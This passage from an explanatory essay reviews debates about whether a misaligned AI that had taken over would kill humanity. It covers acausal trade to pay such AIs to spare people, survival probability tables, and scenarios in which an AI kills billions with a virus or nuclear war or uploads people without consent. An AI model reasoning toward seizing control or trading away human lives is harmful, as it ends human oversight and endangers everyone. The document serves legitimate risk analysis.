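This is a good reason to expect that humans would be the highest bidders for Earth, but they would still have to match what the AI could get by using the same resources elsewhere. If other buyers would give it two planets of paperclips for every planet it sold them, sparing Earth would cost it two planets instead of one. If the AI could sell everything it loses through a delay at the same rate, both c and the survivors' payment would double. At 10⁻⁸ that would hardly matter, but at a one-in-a-million survival rate it would raise the payment from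 1% to 2% of everything the survivors own.

Soares argued that paperclips take the fewest resources to make in a universe that already has a paperclip maximizer, and that kind aliens could support flourishing civilizations most efficiently in a universe with an aligned AI. These transaction costs would probably ruin an even swap, but they are a weaker objection to a trade in which the buyers value what they get 100,000 times as much as what they give up.

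### Paying in the right currency

The survivors can pay an AI only in something it wants, and the AI that took over in another branch may not want paperclips. Soares pictured 1% of humanity's branches surviving, 1% filling up with paperclips, 1% with giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors would have trouble working out what had killed everyone else and would have many kinds of AI to pay. He thought they might still spend some stars on a mixture of plausible goals and get humans "an asteroid in lots of places" in return. He called the prospect "pretty dicey" and said it would require low transaction costs, values that saturate quickly enough and good enough knowledge of what the AIs wanted.

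The problem hardly arises in Matolcsi's simulations, because the simulators can examine the AI before they reward it. For a trade based only on prediction, he proposed that survivors simulate the creation of many misaligned AIs to learn how often each goal occurs, and divide their payments in those proportions. As with the quantum wheel, each AI's share of the payments would match its share of the sacrifices. He said he was a little worried about getting this argument wrong.

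The estimates would not have to be very accurate. Suppose the survivors pay ten times the minimum. If they think a goal arises in one lost branch in a thousand when it arises in one in a hundred, AIs with that goal get a tenth of the intended payment and just break even. At a one-in-ten survival rate, paying ten times the minimum still takes less than a millionth of the survivors' resources. But if the survivors overlook a goal, they pay nothing toward it, and an AI with that goal has no reason to cooperate if it can predict this.

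Matolcsi was more worried about goals that survivors would refuse to serve. Because developers train AIs on human data, an AI might have strong preferences about what happens to humans or other sentient beings. He would not mind giving planets to an AI that wanted to fill them with rats on heroin. But with some goals, giving the AI ten planets would be an atrocity, and other goals might concern the people in its own world, whose freedom he would not trade away. In these cases, he would try to find a substitute that the AI considered equally good. If it loved fox hunting, for example, he might offer it 30 planets instead of ten if it hunted unfeeling robot foxes. He thought that no acceptable compromise might be possible with some AIs, and that such an AI might destroy Earth even if it believed it was in a simulation.

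### What the money does not buy

Even an AI that accepts the offer might kill a great many people before it can keep its side of the deal. Matolcsi thought that offering an AI fewer planets if it killed people would have almost no influence on it while it was racing to take over before humans or a rival AI stopped it. Such an AI would have no reason to use nuclear weapons on Papua New Guinea, but losing a few planets would not deter it from destroying the United States if that improved its chances of winning.

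Under the formula for the survivors' payment, paying AIs to give up attacks that improve their chances of winning would be expensive. An attack that raises an AI's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth about a hundredth of the universe to it. If a tenth of the measure survives, compensating AIs for giving up such attacks would take 9% of everything the survivors own. For attacks worth ten percentage points, it would take 90%. One commenter similarly expected the price to be much higher than a ten-millionth for altering the AI's takeover plans, rather than only what it did once it was nearly in control.

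The same commenter doubted that a payment based on prediction could influence these early decisions. The AI has to give up the most during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilizations will do. If its behavior does not depend on what they would pay, they have no reason to pay for it. The commenter thought a well-specified binding promise might help, but only if people in other branches, or aliens, made similar promises.

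People who survive the fighting might not go on living on Earth. Habryka expected that the AI might quickly scan some brains and revive humanity a few years later, and said he would be surprised if it left people alive today undisturbed. Greenblatt thought that running the scanned people afterward in a reasonable way would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe, and that saving them in the first place would demand more of the AI.

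The rewards Matolcsi listed were only eight planets higher for leaving people physically alive than for uploading them. If leaving people physically alive delays the AI by a year, it loses several galaxies to gain those eight planets, and would do better to scan everyone for upload. Matolcsi said that survivors should give significantly more to an AI that cared about delay. This would protect people's bodies only if the extra reward for physical survival were larger than what the AI loses through the delay.

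Whether storage counts as survival depends on what people value. Soares thought it would still be fair to say an AI had killed us all if it saved humanity to disk and might sell copies to aliens. A commenter on his 2022 post noted that if humans or aliens thought a person had to continue physically to survive, aliens might pay to keep our bodies alive instead of buying our scanned minds.

The commenter also warned that aliens with frightening values might be interested in human bodies and minds. Stored minds are especially vulnerable because, as Greenblatt observed, the AI can copy them for free. It could sell one copy of a person to a kind buyer and another to a cruel one, so a generous buyer would also have to pay the AI not to sell to anyone else.

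## The probabilities each side stated

Participants in the debate gave probabilities for different events, and two people's numbers conflict only if they are for the same event. A misaligned AI could take over without killing anybody, kill billions and spare the rest, or kill everyone. The people it spared might keep Earth, or they might live in shelters while the AI's factories boiled the oceans.

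For his forecasts in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt defined takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of the civilization that began on Earth. He excluded cases in which humans hand over power in a deal that the AIs largely keep. He defined extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He counted people as dead if an AI rewired them into somebody extremely different without their consent, or if it replaced them with digital copies and they would object to this even after thinking it over.

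Many of the probabilities are also conditional on a takeover, so they differ from the overall probability of extinction. If Alice gives takeover a 35% chance and is sure it would kill everyone, her overall probability of extinction is 35%. If Bob gives takeover an 85% chance and thinks it would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, his is 42.5%. Bob's overall probability is higher, even though only he thinks an AI in control might spare people.

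This confusion came up with Greenblatt's post, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. One reader had to go back and check whether his 25% chance of extinction assumed a takeover, and asked him to state this in the conclusion. The LessWrong version now does. The copy on the site of his employer, Redwood Research, states the condition near the top but not in the final summary.

An expected death toll is also different from the chance of a disaster of a given size. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions. Greenblatt expected a takeover to kill about 50% of people on average, based on a 25% chance of extinction and an average of 35% of people dying otherwise. If "billions" means at least a quarter of eight billion people, Greenblatt's figures are consistent with any probability of billions dying from 35% to 100%. The probability would be 100% if every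 takeover with survivors killed exactly 35% of people, and 35% if most of those takeovers killed just under a quarter and the rest killed nearly everybody.

### Who said what

| Who | When | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 2022 | The AI leaves humans something on game-theoretic grounds | People build a paperclip maximizer | No figure; "pretty confident" that it won't |
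| Christiano | 2023 | Billions of people die | Takeover | About 50% |
| Soares | 2023 | The AI keeps humans around and warps them | Takeover | At least 1 in 1,000 |
| Matolcsi | 2024 | Everyone dies | Takeover (implied) | No estimate; argues against more than 80% |
| Probably Greenblatt | 2024 | Takeover | None | About 35% |
| Probably Greenblatt | 2024 | Everyone you know dies | Takeover | Unsure whether it is above 50% |
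| Soares | 2024 | "Oblivion" | An intelligence explosion | No figure |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | 2025 | A superintelligence gives up resources to keep a promise to humans | People make a deal with it while it is young | No figure; they say it won't |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Everyone dies | Takeover | About 25% |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Average share of people who die | Takeover | About 50% |

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said the chance of billions of deaths was more like 50% than 99%. His probability that a takeover would kill everyone was therefore at most 50%, and could have been much lower.

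Matolcsi ended *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* by calling his argument "a pretty strong case" against a probability above 80% that the AI kills literally everyone, but he did not give his own estimate. A commenter, apparently Greenblatt, added that the AI might be slightly kind, as another reason to doubt such a high number. Matolcsi answered that he had left kindness out on purpose because it was a separate argument that Christiano had already made. Someone who accepts both arguments should therefore give a lower probability than someone who accepts only the trade argument.

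Soares's top suggestion for what to anticipate after an intelligence explosion was "oblivion". He told anyone who insisted that nobody can experience death to expect something weird, because many entities would bid for copies of people and few of the bidders would be friends. He attached no probability to this, and he wrote it before conceding part of the argument about payment. He had also expressed his confidence only in words in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*.

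Other people attributed numbers to Soares. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, a commenter who was probably Greenblatt took Soares to put the chance of takeover at about 85%. Matolcsi wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky tell people with "90+%" probability that AI will kill their children. These figures are not quite consistent, because death from a takeover cannot be more likely than the takeover itself. Acausal trade bears on whether an AI already in control would kill everyone, and neither figure is a probability of that.

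By 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky were stating their view as a flat prediction, as in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "It" means superintelligence. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they allow that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honorable humans, but they expect this to stop when the AI becomes a superintelligence. They also say that even an AI with some preference for keeping promises would "almost surely" find a better way to satisfy it than by keeping humans free and flourishing.

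### How Greenblatt reached his estimate

Greenblatt first wrote his notes, which he described as low-effort, to explain why he expected many more deaths than someone else did. They also became a reply to Soares and Yudkowsky, because he found it implausible that an AI takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone.

He considered three ways a takeover might kill people. The AI might kill them to win or keep power, its industry might make Earth uninhabitable, or the AI might actively want to kill them or change them beyond recognition.

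Industry would kill everyone by default, in his view, if the AI had no motive to keep humans alive. But he thought that keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and that the delay would take well under a billionth of its eventual resources. A very weak motive could therefore be enough. He gave an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a weak motive, either because it cared about humans or because somebody would compensate it for sparing them. He gave a 20% chance that a weak motive would fail to protect people, which leaves

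0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70% for a motive that exists and is enough.

A weak motive could fail for several reasons. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay matters more to it than a millionth of its resources. Several AIs might be racing to expand, and any that stopped to protect humans would lose a large share to the others. Or the AI might never act on the motive. Greenblatt observed that people and organizations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work.

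He then adjusted his estimate for two possibilities. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would care enough about human survival to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on it, which would overcome most of these problems. The AI also might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate was a 25% chance that industry would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

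He thought an AI that actively wanted to kill people was unlikely, and gave it a 4% chance of causing extinction. If industry did not wipe people out, he gave the violence of the takeover a 5% chance of doing so. Treating these as independent, the probability of extinction is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%,

which is close to his rounded figure of 25%.

Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. In the comments, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or harms them about as badly, at perhaps 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If both figures cover only industrial expansion, as his wording suggests, the calculation above gives about 32% for extinction.

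In the same comments, he gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough about humans to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping them alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide an incentive of that size, assuming that the AI cared about acausal trade and that nobody would offer it more for some other outcome. He attributed perhaps 60% of his hope that the AI would have a weak motive to spare humans to trade and 40% to the AI's own preferences, but said he didn't really know. In another reply he put the chance that the AI would care enough at roughly 50%, so none of these figures is very firm.

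If the two sources of motivation were independent and both of his conditions held, the probability that at least one source was present would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or about 84%, close to the 85% in his post. If there were only an even chance that the conditions held, the probability would fall to about 59%. Without trade, only the 35% would remain, and the 20% chance that a weak motive fails would reduce the probability of a sufficient motive to 28%. His estimate would then be much closer to Soares's view. Trade here includes ordinary dealings with aliens the AI might meet later, so acausal trade accounts for only part of the difference.

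Greenblatt did not think people should act very differently depending on whether they expected a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. In either case, humans would lose control of their future, and the future would probably be much worse.

### Whether the AI would care at all

A reader of the version on Redwood Research's site followed the same reasoning but could not put the chance of an AI having even a weak motive above 10–15%. With that range, Greenblatt's first calculation gives an 8–12% chance of a sufficient motive, instead of 68%. This change alone raises the chance that industry kills a large fraction of people from about one in three, before his adjustments, to about nine in ten.

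The reader gave a 1% chance that the AI's training would make it care about humans in the right way. As an example, the reader imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to avoid killing them, but not the reachable universe. The reader thought that people who could instill such precise concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too, and that an imperfect version would more likely lead the AI to fill its world with crude simulated humans who praise its work all day.

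Greenblatt assumed a weaker kind of success. He thought a small preference for respecting what existing people want could appear without serious effort beyond what makes commercial sense. An AI could have such a preference and still take over, because it would want nearly everything else more. The reader's argument is stronger for an AI that values humans highly than for one only slightly reluctant to kill them.

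A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a slight preference does not translate into a small share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that would rather have the galaxy will take it.

Greenblatt replied that this describes a different kind of caring. Some agents will spend a fixed share of their resources on something, such as a billionth, however rich they become, while others will give up a fixed amount. He was predicting the first kind, and noted that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Another commenter thought this reluctance was a quirk of human minds that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share.

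The estimates depend more on whether a weak motive to spare humans would fail than on the exact length of the delay. Greenblatt put the chance of failure at 20%, while the commenter with the peaches thought the motive would fail by default. Greenblatt also accepted that an AI would not spare humans if it cared only about how matter ends up arranged. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which kind of AI current training methods would produce at that level of ability.

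### How often anyone succeeds, and whether they would pay

The estimates for trade depend partly on how many civilizations align their AIs. The commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* who put the chance of takeover at 35% guessed that, even in the worst tenth of cases, 30% of civilizations in a position like ours would avoid one. They also argued that Soares, who put the chance of takeover at about 85%, should find it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of such civilizations fail. If one in a thousand succeeded, that would be enough to trade for the survival of all the others.

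Soares doubted that even 1% of human branches going back 12,000 years survive, assuming that the people around us fail. But he was willing to assume that evolved life in general succeeds about 1% of the time. Greenblatt had suggested 1% as a conservative figure, along with a willingness to devote a millionth of the resources to saving aliens. Multiplied together, these give one hundred-millionth of all resources, enough to compensate AIs for about a year's delay by Matolcsi's upper estimate. Soares objected to the millionth because he expected civilizations to save their closer relatives first. Once aliens are included, he and Greenblatt therefore disagree more about civilizations' willingness to compensate the AIs than about their ability to do so.

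The reader who gave 10–15% for any motive at all gave 1% for trade with surviving human branches and 5–10% for trade with aliens. The reader thought aliens would make that trade only if enough of them felt a sadness about humans ceasing to exist that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave trade less than a 50% chance of saving people from something like death, and said that only doubt about their own reasoning kept them from going below 1%. They expected many bidders who wanted different things. Some might want humans to live freely, but others might want an untouched copy in storage, or a pleasant zoo arranged for their own purposes.

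Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that was nearly as bad as killing them. He also pointed out that opinions about trade and kindness tend to go together. If he learned that humans, on reflection, would not care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less from both aliens and AIs. Someone who doubts kindness will therefore usually give trade a low probability too.

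### How violent the takeover would be

Matolcsi accepted that acausal trade would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. Even if the AI's industry were certain to kill nobody, Greenblatt's other two figures would still give about a 9% chance of extinction.

He expected the takeover to kill around a quarter of people on average, but thought it could kill almost nobody or a majority. He found a comparison with human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's population, moderately persuasive. Commenters replied that coup leaders want people to rule and countries to trade with, whereas an AI needs neither. One thought that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have good reason to release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to do without people.

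Another commenter worried that an AI might start a nuclear war, because nuclear weapons are more dangerous to people than to machines. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with under a billion people dying in the explosions. The commenter had believed that nobody knew whether anyone would survive the resulting nuclear winter, but then accepted that this was probably out of date.

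Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how strong the AI is when it acts. A very powerful AI can win without killing many people, and one that gains power slowly may avoid killing because killing would provoke resistance. A weak AI in a hurry has the most to gain from killing people. Greenblatt thought that having many rogue AIs would also make mass death more likely, since only one would need to benefit from a pandemic.

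### What counts as surviving

The commenter who put so little hope in trade expected an AI to scan people's brains even if it wanted to preserve humanity. The AI could sell the scans to the widest range of buyers, and could rebuild the solar system later if a buyer asked. The commenter thought most people might come to accept life as a digital copy, but that with their present beliefs they would regard being uploaded without their consent as closer to death than survival.

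Greenblatt was tempted not to count uploading as death if the person would be content with it on reflection. He didn't think this choice changed his numbers much. He expected an AI with a motive to preserve people to respect their wishes in most cases, because keeping their bodies alive would require only a slightly longer delay. Someone who expects the AI to upload everyone, and counts that as death, can agree with him about its motives and still estimate a much higher death toll.

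One commenter estimated how much computation an AI would give up by keeping people in physical form. The commenter assumed that an 80-kilogram person needs 100 times that mass to live in minimal comfort, and that a kilogram of matter could perform 10³⁵ operations a second. Supporting one person for one second would then use up about 10³⁹ operations, or roughly three billion years of work by all the computers now in existence. The commenter concluded that an AI would not keep people alive except as uploads. The estimate doesn't settle the matter, because the AI's total resources are larger still. Greenblatt considered the share of those resources lost by leaving humans an entire star negligible next to the share lost to the delay at the start.

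He also counted people as survivors if they lived in shelters on a ruined planet. He thought preserving Earth would probably still take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but more than keeping people in shelters, so an AI with a very weak motive to spare people might not preserve Earth. Matolcsi wanted a trade that would let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. None of the numbers in the table is a probability for that outcome.
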